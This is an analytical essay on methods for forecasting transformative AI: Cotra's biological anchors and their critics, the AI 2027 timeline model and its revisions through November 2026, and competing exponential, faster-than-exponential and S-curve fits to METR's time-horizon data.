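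## Biological anchors: a compute trend with an unknown threshold

Ajeya Cotra forecast advanced AI from the growth of computing power before METR had a time horizon to extrapolate or Epoch AI had an index. She wrote *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, and warned readers that it might contain errors.

Compute has an advantage over benchmark scores because the size of an increase is clear. Researchers count compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, so 10^26 FLOP is exactly ten times 10^25. But a forecast also needs a threshold. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra wanted to know when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Nobody has built such a system, so researchers have not been able to measure how much compute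 it takes.

### Why not extrapolate abilities?

Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, explains the choice of compute in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* He writes that it would be convenient to plot how impressive AI is and extend the line to the level of a scientist, but he doubts anyone could define the vertical axis without fierce disagreement among experts. He has often heard one AI researcher call a result huge and another call the same result minor.

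AI also doesn't acquire abilities in the order that people do. Computers were superhuman at chess in 1997, long before they could reliably tell pictures of dogs from pictures of cats. If AI matches insects first, then mice, then monkeys, it may show little sign of scientific ability until just before it can do science. Karnofsky also considered that AI might first do all tasks that take a person one second, then all tasks that take ten seconds. This progression is close to what METR later measured, but he expected it to be confusing to extrapolate too.

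He therefore prefers to track an underlying cause. For example, water that has warmed from 70 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit isn't bubbling, but we can predict that it will bubble at 212. We know that threshold only because we have boiled water before, and we have not yet observed the equivalent threshold for AI.

### Six guesses at the threshold

Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. The human brain is the only proof that general intelligence is possible, so she estimated the computation behind it in six ways, which she called anchors.

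The lifetime anchor is the computation that a human brain does between birth and age 32. Epoch AI puts the raw figure at about 10^27 FLOP. Cotra raised it tenfold, partly because human designs are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts.

The evolution anchor is the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 of our ancestors were alive at any one time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. The total is about 10^41 FLOP.

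Three neural network anchors assume a model that does as much computation per second of experience as a brain. Scaling laws then give the amount of training data, which depends on what Cotra calls the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. This could be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a company. Cotra used three ranges: 1 second to 17 minutes, 17 minutes to 12 days, and 12 days to 32 years. She considered the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in her forecast.

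The genome anchor uses the same brain-like speed but assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with a long horizon.

Cotra used her own judgement to give the six anchors a combined weight of 90% and reserve 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* quotes David Roodman, who reviewed a draft and whose main criticism was of this "ecumenical" approach.

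### From compute to dates

Cotra then extrapolated three trends. The price of compute halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen by a factor of a million. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given task every 2 to 3 years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor. After 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every 2 years, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

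If algorithms take 2.5 years, these rates add up to 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 doublings a year. Effective compute, which is affordable compute adjusted for better algorithms, then grows tenfold every 2.6 years:

date = starting year + 2.6 × log10(compute required / effective compute at the start)

The table applies this formula to the median of each anchor, assuming for illustration that effective compute is 10^27 FLOP at the start of 2025. In the last column, spending stops growing in 2040, and effective compute then grows tenfold only every 4.2 years.

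| Anchor | Weight | FLOP required | Date if growth never slows | Date if spending stops growing in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Short horizon | 15% | 10^32 | 2038 | 2038 |
| Genome | 10% | 10^33 | 2040 | 2041 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2044 | 2047 |
| Long horizon | 20% | 10^37 | 2051 | 2057 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2061 | 2074 |

The evolution anchor requires ten trillion times as much compute as the lifetime anchor, but the dates are only 33 years apart if growth never slows, and 46 years apart if spending levels off. If growth never slows, a 1,000-fold error in the threshold moves the date by less than eight years. The method can therefore produce a usable range of dates from a very imprecise estimate of the threshold, as long as exponential growth continues. If all growth stopped in 2040, the four highest anchors, which carry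 70% of the weight, would never be reached.

Cotra's full model gives each anchor a wide probability distribution and includes all the limits on growth. According to Epoch AI, it put the probability of transformative AI at about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* lists a median of 2090 under her conservative assumptions and 2040 under her aggressive ones, with the probability by 2036 ranging from 2% to 45%.

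Two years later, Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, put the probability of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median moved from 2050 to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) noted in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. Her three main reasons were that she now set a lower bar for transformative AI, since automating AI research might be enough, that training with short horizons seemed more likely to work, and that AI had progressed surprisingly fast. The first two reasons lowered her estimate of the threshold, although nobody had measured it in the meantime.

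### Moravec's forecast and Yudkowsky's objection

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar forecast. He estimated from studies of the retina that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second, then extended the trend in computer speed to predict that supercomputers would reach that figure, and that AI would match people, in about 2010. His 20-year extrapolation of computer speed was nearly right, since supercomputers reached the figure in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive.

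Yudkowsky makes Moravec his main example in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue with past and present forecasters. He argues that the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much compute they need given what they know. Forecasters can plot the first, but they can hardly measure the second and know almost nothing about the third. Ignorance of any one of them is enough to make the predicted date unreliable.

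Yudkowsky compares compute to electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy very differently, and he expects them to use computation just as differently. The comparison is a little unfair to Cotra, because scaling laws show that a given training method improves predictably with more compute. But we can't tell from those laws how much compute is enough, and developers may change the method.

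Cotra had modeled better methods as a steady fall in the compute required. Yudkowsky replied that at her rate, someone in 2006 could have built a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program from a decade later. He finds this absurd because researchers in 2006 were only starting to learn how to train deep networks, and more compute would not have replaced the missing ideas.

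He also mentions Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's median, published in 2020, was 2050.

### Is the forecast an upper bound?

Karnofsky replied that the anchors are better at bounding the date than at pinpointing it. If developers could afford to build transformative AI by brute force in 2050, they would probably have built it by then, either that way or by a cheaper method found earlier. The estimate would then be a soft upper bound even if Yudkowsky is right that methods will change.

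This reply assumes that brute force would work. Yudkowsky doubted that, suspecting that a scaled-up version of the GPT design of the time would stall not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something close to existing designs would probably work, given enough compute and decades of further innovation. AI has since advanced far beyond GPT-3, which favours Karnofsky's view. But developers also added reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning, so nobody has tested whether the 2021 design would have advanced as far without changes.

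Even if the bound holds, it doesn't justify 2050 as a median. Cotra thought her model overestimated the probability in the near term, because of bottlenecks such as regulation, and underestimated it in the long term, because people would find other routes. She treated the result as a rough central estimate, which requires these errors to more or less cancel.

Yudkowsky had a similar problem, since he called the estimate both uninformative and predictably too late. In the dialogue, his opponents point out that he can't derive the second claim from a number he considers worthless. He concedes that they are partly right and separates the two claims. He thinks the anchors provide very little evidence about timing, and he expects AI sooner for other reasons.

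Karnofsky also defended Moravec's forecast of human-level AI by 2010. He argued that most people in 1988 would have said it was nowhere in sight, so if it arrives in the 2020s or 2030s, Moravec will have been much closer than they were. As for Platt's law, Karnofsky's own median was 40 years away, and some people who used Cotra's report put theirs at 15 years or less. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* calls her method the best available source of a best guess, but acknowledges that it has little history behind it.

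Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a simpler version of the argument on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, they accept that a line which has been straight for years will often stay straight for another year or two. But nobody knows which height on the line corresponds to the event that matters. For example, a forecaster could predict a model's perplexity and still not know how well it would play chess.

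The objection applies to any measure, including time horizons and the ECI, but it is weaker when an ability already exists in a limited form, because forecasters can watch how it improves as the measure rises. If an event has never happened, forecasters learn each year only that the threshold is higher than the current value, which can rule out the lowest guesses but can't set an upper limit.

### Erdil's case for first principles

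In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argues that forecasters should rely more on reasoning like Cotra's. He accepts that extrapolation is often the better method for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level. But he expects most of the economic gains to come from tasks AI can't yet do, which have no trend to extrapolate.

His examples are forecasts by people who assumed that future AI would be a better version of the AI they had. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne tied automation to a programmer's ability to write down explicit rules. AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do left out programming, mathematics and image generation.

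Erdil sees the same mistake in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu counted 20% of tasks as exposed to AI and 23% of those as worth automating, so AI would affect 4.6% of all tasks. Costs on those tasks would fall by 15%, raising productivity by about 18% on them and by about 0.8% across the economy. If AI learned to do 60% of tasks and 70% of those were worth automating, the same arithmetic would give an economy-wide gain of about 7%. The result depends mostly on the list of tasks, which Acemoglu based on existing AI.

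Erdil starts instead from what was sufficient for the brain: computing speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, training compute of 10^24 FLOP, a lifetime of data, and a good enough learning algorithm. AI developers have the first three for most tasks, and passed 10^24 FLOP in about 2023. They lack the algorithm, and evolution can't have used more than 10^45 FLOP to find the brain's learning algorithm.

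He assumes that the compute needed to discover such an algorithm lies between what people have already used, at most about 10^30 FLOP, and 10^45 FLOP, with each factor of ten equally likely. If cumulative compute grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover 3 of the 15 factors of ten, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong, then says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

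The 10% estimate implies that current abilities don't rule out human-level AI by 2030, but it depends heavily on the upper limit. With a limit of 10^35 instead of 10^45, the same method gives 60% before halving. Biological estimates are also very imprecise. Erdil's estimate of the training compute for a human lifetime is a thousandth of the raw figure in Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report. Moravec also reasoned from first principles, so Erdil's list of failed extrapolations doesn't show that his own method is more accurate.

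### How the inputs turned out

By 2026, forecasters could check Cotra's trends against several years of data. In the Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander reports that she was close on spending and the price of compute but did not allow for longer training runs. Her big error was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient a year, when they actually became about 200% more efficient.

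Alexander puts the total growth in effective compute at 3.6-fold a year in Cotra's forecast and 10.7-fold in reality. The 3.6-fold figure is higher than the 2.5-fold implied by Cotra's long-run rates, presumably because she expected spending to rise especially fast before 2025. The table shows how much the growth rate matters.

| Growth in effective compute | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a trillionfold | Time from lifetime anchor to evolution anchor |
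|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 2.6 years | 31 years | 33 years |
| 3.6-fold a year | 1.8 years | 22 years | 23 years |
| 10.7-fold a year | 1.0 years | 12 years | 13 years |

Alexander puts the distance between GPT-3 and transformative AI at about twelve orders of magnitude. Over that distance, the error in the growth rate shifts the forecast by ten years, while an error of a factor of 1,000 in the threshold shifts it by three to five years. Most critics had attacked the anchors, which are used to estimate the threshold.

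Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, halved every 16 months. She then assumed a slower rate, because nobody can directly optimise the training of a transformative model before one exists. But a threefold gain each year is a halving every 7.6 months, so even the study's rate would have been much too slow. According to Alexander, later research found that algorithmic progress is far faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet.

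This reduces compute's advantage as a measure. FLOP have a fixed meaning, but effective compute depends on which task a researcher uses to measure algorithmic progress, and the measured rates can differ tenfold between tasks. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety group, also criticised Cotra for using single values for such rates instead of distributions, which made the model overconfident. Alexander notes that the model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the median forecast of early 2026.

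In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up its own development, with a median of 2043. Alexander reports that John Crox corrected the inputs using Epoch AI's growth figures and got 2030. Alexander observes that this matches current opinion, but a match between two forecasts doesn't test either of them.

The threshold has barely been tested. If effective compute started at GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and grew 10.7-fold a year, it passed the lifetime anchor's median in about 2025, and no change on the scale of the industrial revolution has followed. Cotra gave that anchor a weight of only 5%, so this barely affects the overall forecast. At the same rate, effective compute would reach the short-horizon anchor in about 2029 and the medium-horizon anchor in about 2032, which would be the first real tests of the anchors with most of the weight.

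Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience needed in training to tell whether a change to the model helped, while METR's is the length of the tasks the trained model can do. METR's results therefore don't rule out the shortest of Cotra's horizons. Alexander thinks they do, because AI can do tasks that take people seconds and hasn't transformed the world. But developers still train models largely by having them predict the next token, which has a very short horizon in Cotra's sense, and those models can now do tasks that take people many hours. If anything, this makes a low threshold more plausible.

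Newer models still include a compute threshold, but it is no longer based on biology. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AI will take over coding at AI companies, uses METR's time horizons to set the effective compute required. Its forecasters can watch time horizons rise, but they still have to guess how long a horizon AI needs to take over coding.

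## The AI 2027 timeline model: how the assumed curve shape sets the date

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after leaving OpenAI in 2024, and his co-authors included Eli Lifland, a forecaster with an excellent track record, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. By publication, that median had moved from 2027 to 2028.

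Alongside the scenario, the group published a timeline model that extrapolated METR's time horizon to forecast a date. That date depended more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the measurements.

### From a time horizon to a superhuman coder

The model used two methods to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do the coding involved in AI research as well as a company's best engineers, but much faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers.

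The first method extrapolated the time horizon from a starting value, using its current doubling time, to a threshold: the horizon at which AI could do an engineer's coding work. The forecasters then added time for developers to make such an AI fast and cheap enough.

The second method, benchmarks and gaps, started with a forecast of when AI would reach a very high score on RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems. The forecasters then estimated how long AI would take to close each gap between the benchmark and the job, such as having to work with much more code or without ready feedback.

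The AI 2027 timeline model gives each quantity a probability distribution and samples from these distributions many times to produce a range of dates. METR's data provided the starting horizon and a rough doubling time, but the forecasters set the threshold and the gaps using their own judgement.

The AI 2027 timeline model gives substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. One argument for this shape is that an AI with fully general ability could do tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become faster than exponential at some point. Kwa of METR considers this a good argument, but it doesn't show when the change should begin or how strong it should be.

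### Why the threshold stops mattering

Suppose the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time before it. The first n doublings then take:

time = d × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

If r is less than 1, r^n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so any number of further doublings takes less than d/(1 − r) months. With d = 4 and r = 0.9, that limit is 40 months, so the time horizon passes every finite threshold, whether a month or a million years, before then.

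The table compares this curve with an ordinary exponential that doubles every 4 months. A working month is 167 hours and a working year is 2,000.

| Starting horizon | Threshold | Constant doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | working month | 38 months | 25 months |
| 15 minutes | working year | 52 months | 30 months |
| 15 minutes | 1,000 working years | 92 months | 36 months |
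| 1 second | working year | 91 months | 36 months |
| 1 nanosecond | working year | 211 months | 40 months |

Raising the threshold from a working month to a thousand working years delays the forecast date by four and a half years on the exponential, but by only 11 months on the faster curve. On the faster curve, the date depends less on the right threshold, which nobody knows, but it also depends on r, which is at least as hard to know.

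In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique of the model. One of its main points was that the starting horizon hardly mattered. The last row of the table gives an extreme example. An AI that could only do tasks that take a person a nanosecond would be useless, yet on the faster curve it reaches year-long tasks in 40 months, only 10 months later than an AI that starts at 15 minutes. A forecast like this depends very little on METR's measurement of what AI can do now.

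In the critique, titotal also objected that little evidence supported this particular curve, and gave several different accounts of AI progress that all roughly fit the existing data. Lifland agreed with some of the criticisms and told titotal that he would change the model's write-up, though the two still disagreed about method.

Others defended the model by saying that AI 2027 based its view on broader reasons and used the model only to check whether its scenario required a huge break from existing trends. But someone who chooses the curve and sets several of its parameters by hand can make almost any scenario pass that check.

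### One parameter, two decades

The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025. The new version has a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor, which plays a similar role to r. Kwa points out that changing this parameter alone can move the forecast date for AI fully automating coding from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for estimating the parameter.

One of the model's authors replied that the date could move even further, because the model also allows slower-than-exponential growth. With that author's other settings, a pure exponential gives 2035. A note on a simpler model, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, gives almost the same range as Kwa, 2028 to 2049. It suggests that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the parameter, and that forecasters would do better to measure how much AI speeds up people's work.

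The range is so wide because the result depends heavily on r, the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after about 27 months when r is 0.85, after 40 months when it is 0.9, and after 80 months when it is 0.95, but it never becomes infinite when r is 1.

To estimate r, a forecaster has to compare the lengths of successive doublings. If r is 0.9, a 4-month doubling is followed by one that is only 12 days shorter. But METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, so each estimate could be off by a whole doubling, or 4 months of progress. Comparing many doublings gives more information, but only if r has stayed the same throughout.

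### How the forecasts moved

The group has since revised its forecasts several times. Kokotajlo gives medians, the dates by which he thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened, but they don't all refer to the same event.

| Forecast | Event | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| December 2025 | automated coder | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | automated coder | mid-2028 |
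| August 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

An intelligence explosion is very rapid progress caused by AI improving AI. The automated coder arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The superhuman AI researcher comes later, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

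AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the April 2025 model had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Kokotajlo's own median moved less, because he had never simply adopted the model's output.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast more than a year earlier, and Lifland's by a similar amount. One reason was the switch to METR's new task suite, Time Horizon 1.1. In Costa's comparison, progress across the same AI models appeared about 20% faster on the new suite than on the old one. Some of the change in the forecasts may have come from the new measure rather than from faster progress.

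By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported only slightly shorter timelines, with better modelling and more evidence behind them.

The AI 2027 team also graded the original scenario and found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace overall, according to Second Thoughts. At that rate, events the scenario placed two years after its start would happen after about three.

But the overall figure of 65% combined very different measures. The revenue of leading AI companies was at 80% of its predicted value, while AI's contribution to the speed of research was at only 17%. Second Thoughts objects that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which give little direct evidence of what AI can do in the real world. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

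The 17% matters most for the scenario because the scenario's later events depend on AI speeding up AI research. Up to that point, the lower estimate in the December model looked justified.

### The November 2026 revision

METR's assessment of Anthropic reversed this. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, as METR estimated, the speed-up from AI is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this speed-up is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

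Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Lifland's median had been about 2030.

They reached this conclusion with several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
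|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste (skill at choosing research directions) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of their own productivity as an exponential | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
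| Run the full model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The methods give dates within about a year and a half of one another, but they are far from independent because most depend on recent evidence from Anthropic. The second depends on employees' own estimates, which METR considered very weak evidence. The Indian Express reported that the average estimate had doubled in a few months.

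The full model gives an earlier date than the straight-line extension of research taste because its runs usually have better research taste by September 2026 and because it allows for further automation of research. The model takes the 1.7 as given, although METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall acceleration would put the speed-up from AI between about 1.2 and 2.6. Requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 as well moved the date later, because the model's runs had typically grown too fast between May and November.

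Keeping only the runs that match an observation is sensible if the model is right and the observed outcome was just unlikely. But the model gave this outcome a prior probability below 4%, which is also a reason to doubt the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in its parameters and structure but reached no firm conclusions, and they describe that analysis as highly preliminary.

Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He warns that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the date dramatically. He also asks whether the forecasters should have reacted so strongly to a few points on a graph, since AI companies had already been describing rapid internal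 progress.

Naam thinks the evidence is against the scenario, because his estimate of the 80% time horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly than the scenario requires. That estimate is very uncertain, and METR's figure for Anthropic also has problems, so neither reliably shows how quickly progress is accelerating.

### An S-curve through the same data

The AI Futures Project expected the curve to bend upwards. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that it might already be bending the other way. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's estimates for 15 leading models:

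time horizon = ceiling / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here k sets how steep the curve is, and t₀ is the inflection point, where the curve begins to flatten. METR's original paper also tried an S-curve and put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues found that it had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

Ge and colleagues' S-curve fit the data more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. If the time horizons are in minutes, as they appear to be, the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes. But they warn that the two curves are not directly comparable, because they fitted theirs to the time horizon itself, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the time horizon.

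A curve fitted in minutes is fitted mainly to the last few models. Underestimating GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes by half is an error of 68 minutes, while underestimating GPT-2's horizon of a few seconds by half is an error of a second or two. METR's method counts both errors equally.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two components, the abilities of the base model and the reasoning that developers add through further training. Each follows its own S-curve, and the time horizon depends on their product. They proved that a product of several S-curves with staggered inflections grows roughly exponentially as long as new curves keep entering their steep phase, then levels off after the last one. For example, if the base model's contribution grows tenfold and stalls just as reasoning begins its own tenfold rise, the product grows a hundredfold with no obvious pause, then stops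 growing unless another component is added.

The two-part model's fit puts the inflection for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026, which was still in the future. All these fits are judged on the same data they were fitted to, and the two-part model has more parameters than METR's exponential.

The researchers wanted to show how fragile the existing forecasts were. They say they did not set out to make a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth is plausible. But when the paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, its title had become *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a stronger claim than the fits can support.

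### What later measurements showed

An S-curve of this form reaches half its ceiling at the inflection. GPT-5 came out two months after the claimed inflection, so a curve that passes close to GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes has to level off at about 4.6 hours or less. METR had already published a higher estimate, 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but that model was not among the 15 in the fit.

Within weeks of the preprint, METR estimated a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. METR had changed its task suite by then, and GPT-5's horizon on the new tasks is about 3 hours, which would raise the ceiling to about 6 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was still twice that, although its confidence interval extended down to 5.3 hours. By November, models such as GPT-6 Astra had reached about 40 hours, a working week.

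An inflection in June 2025 is very hard to defend. After an inflection, the time horizon should gain fewer hours each month, but it gained about 1.5 hours a month from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and about 4 hours a month from Opus 4.6 to GPT-6 Astra. METR also found in its November update that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America.

The two-part model places the inflection in June 2026, which is too recent to check properly. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon would have been about 22 hours then. If base models have nearly stopped contributing, it should level off at roughly double that, or 45 hours. Models released in 2027 should show whether it does, provided METR can still measure them. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their update that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure.

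### Trends end, but when?

Scott Alexander makes fun of the Pennsylvania forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve). He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but objects to people assuming it will do so just as they happen to be looking at it. United Nations forecasters kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters kept predicting the same for solar installations, but both trends continued for years.

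His example of a trend that did end is the airspeed record. Propeller aircraft improved until they approached their limits, then jets replaced them and improved in turn. The last technology in the series reached about 3,500 km/h, and the record has stood since because nobody had enough reason to pay for anything faster.

Propellers did reach their limits, but a forecast that airspeed would therefore plateau would have been wrong, because new technology replaced them. The two-part model of AI progress is very similar, with growth continuing as long as new technologies keep replacing exhausted ones. Alexander and the Pennsylvania researchers agree that breakthroughs could stop, but they disagree about what to assume when nobody knows whether they will.

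Alexander's preferred answer is to understand the process. An engineer could have estimated the top speed of each kind of engine, and an economist could have worked out whether anyone would pay for the next. For a trend that we don't understand, he suggests Lindy's law, which gives a process an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. With the distribution he uses, a trend that is T years old has this chance of lasting at least t more years:

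chance = T / (T + t)

Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, which made it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two more years is then 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The same formula gives an 80% range of 9 months to 63 years for the trend's remaining life, so the formula is a weak guide to any particular date.

The estimate also depends on when the trend began. Epoch AI found that progress on its index sped up in April 2024. The faster trend was about 2.6 years old in November 2026, so a forecaster who extends it alone faces a 43% chance that it will end within two years.

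Alexander picked his examples because the predicted plateaus failed to appear, so we can't use them to estimate how often such predictions fail. But they show that a general belief in limits is not enough to predict when a slowdown will happen. Similarly, the argument that the time horizon must eventually become infinite is not enough to predict when it will.

### Three curves that fit the past

Every curve in the table starts at GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours in September 2026, with an initial growth rate of one doubling per 3.6 months. The S-curve has a ceiling of 400 hours, and on the fastest curve each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

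| Curve | 12 months earlier | 6 months earlier | September 2026 | 12 months later | 24 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 3.4 hours | 12 hours | 40 hours | 240 hours | 380 hours |
| Exponential | 4.0 hours | 13 hours | 40 hours | 400 hours | 4,100 hours |
| Faster than exponential | 6.0 hours | 15 hours | 40 hours | 580 hours | 55,000 hours |

The curves differ by less than a factor of two over the past year, which is within METR's usual error for a single model. Two years ahead, they differ by a factor of more than 140. The estimate of about 3 hours for GPT-5, released 13 months before GPT-6 Astra, is slightly closer to the S-curve than to the others, but the difference is too small to be much evidence for that curve.

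An S-curve is hard to recognise early because it starts out close to an exponential and falls below it gradually. The percentage shortfall equals the percentage of the ceiling reached, so the curve is 10% below the exponential at 10% of the ceiling and 50% below it at the inflection point. If each measurement can be off by a factor of two, no single measurement can reveal the slowdown much before the inflection point, though a long run of measurements could reveal it somewhat earlier.

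A longer history doesn't settle whether growth is faster than exponential either. Suppose GPT-2 could do 2-second tasks in February 2019, the first doubling took 8 months, and each later doubling was 5% shorter than the one before. This curve gives about 5 minutes for GPT-4, compared with the estimate of 4 that Nguyen and Fithian cite. It gives 12 hours for Opus 4.6, the same as METR's figure, and reaches 40 hours in about September 2026. Its largest error is for OpenAI's o1, which it puts at 76 minutes instead of 40.

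The curve fits well for one with so few parameters, although choosing them after seeing the data makes a good fit easier. On this curve, the time horizon becomes infinite in mid-2032. A trend whose growth rate changed once, in 2024, and that has doubled every 3.6 months since then fits recent models about as well but never becomes infinite.

The choice between the two curves makes little difference for nearby thresholds. One reaches tasks that take a working year at 18 months after GPT-6 Astra's release, and the other at 20 months. The S-curve with a ceiling of 400 hours never reaches tasks that long.

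## How the cases differ, and how precise a date can be

METR's data can't yet distinguish an S-curve from an exponential or something faster, so a forecaster who wants a date needs other evidence to decide how far to trust the trend. One source of evidence is how well trend forecasts have worked elsewhere. The table compares the eight cases on four conditions that could plausibly make extrapolation work. Costa set similar conditions for AI forecasts, such as an explicit target, a proper way to convert scores between successive versions of a benchmark, and error bars that account for many results coming from the same source.

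| Case | Is the measure the target? | Did the instrument stay fixed? | Do hindcasts exist? | Has anyone seen the threshold? | How forecasts fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology costs | yes | mostly | yes, for over 50 technologies | yes, a price | fairly well |
| Scaling laws | no | yes, within one company's runs | yes, from small models to large | not for new abilities | loss very well, abilities unevenly |
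| Benchmark scores | only if the score is what matters | no | yes, short ones | yes, a score | wrong in both directions |
| METR's time horizon | partly | no | limited | no | old trend too slow |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | no | no | limited | no | steady, then a bend in 2024 |
| Work inside companies | nearly | no, the mix of tasks changes | no | no | too early to say |
| Biological anchors | no | raw compute yes, effective compute no | no | no | inputs mixed, date open |
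| AI 2027 timeline model | no | no | no | no | dates revised both ways |

Forecasts of technology costs and of the loss have the best records. In both cases forecasters extended a quantity that kept its meaning throughout, and they could first test the method on past data or small models. But two successes are little evidence. Cost curves meet all four conditions, so they can't show us which one matters most. The AI cases also overlap, since the AI 2027 model extrapolates METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's index closely follows the logarithm of that horizon. There are perhaps four or five separate cases, and the cost data over-represent technologies that got cheaper.

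Moravec's 1988 forecast is unusually informative because the trend in computer speed held while the assumed link to human-level AI failed.

For AI, the forecasts graded in the last column are mostly forecasts of the measure. For example, Cotra used the old trend to calculate a time horizon for the end of 2026, and GPT-6 Astra had reached about twice that by September. Nobody can yet grade forecasts of AI doing research unaided, because it hasn't happened.

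### From the time horizon to a date

Even if the time horizon keeps growing exponentially, forecasting a date requires a starting value, a doubling time and a threshold, and perhaps a correction for the gap between benchmark tasks and real work.

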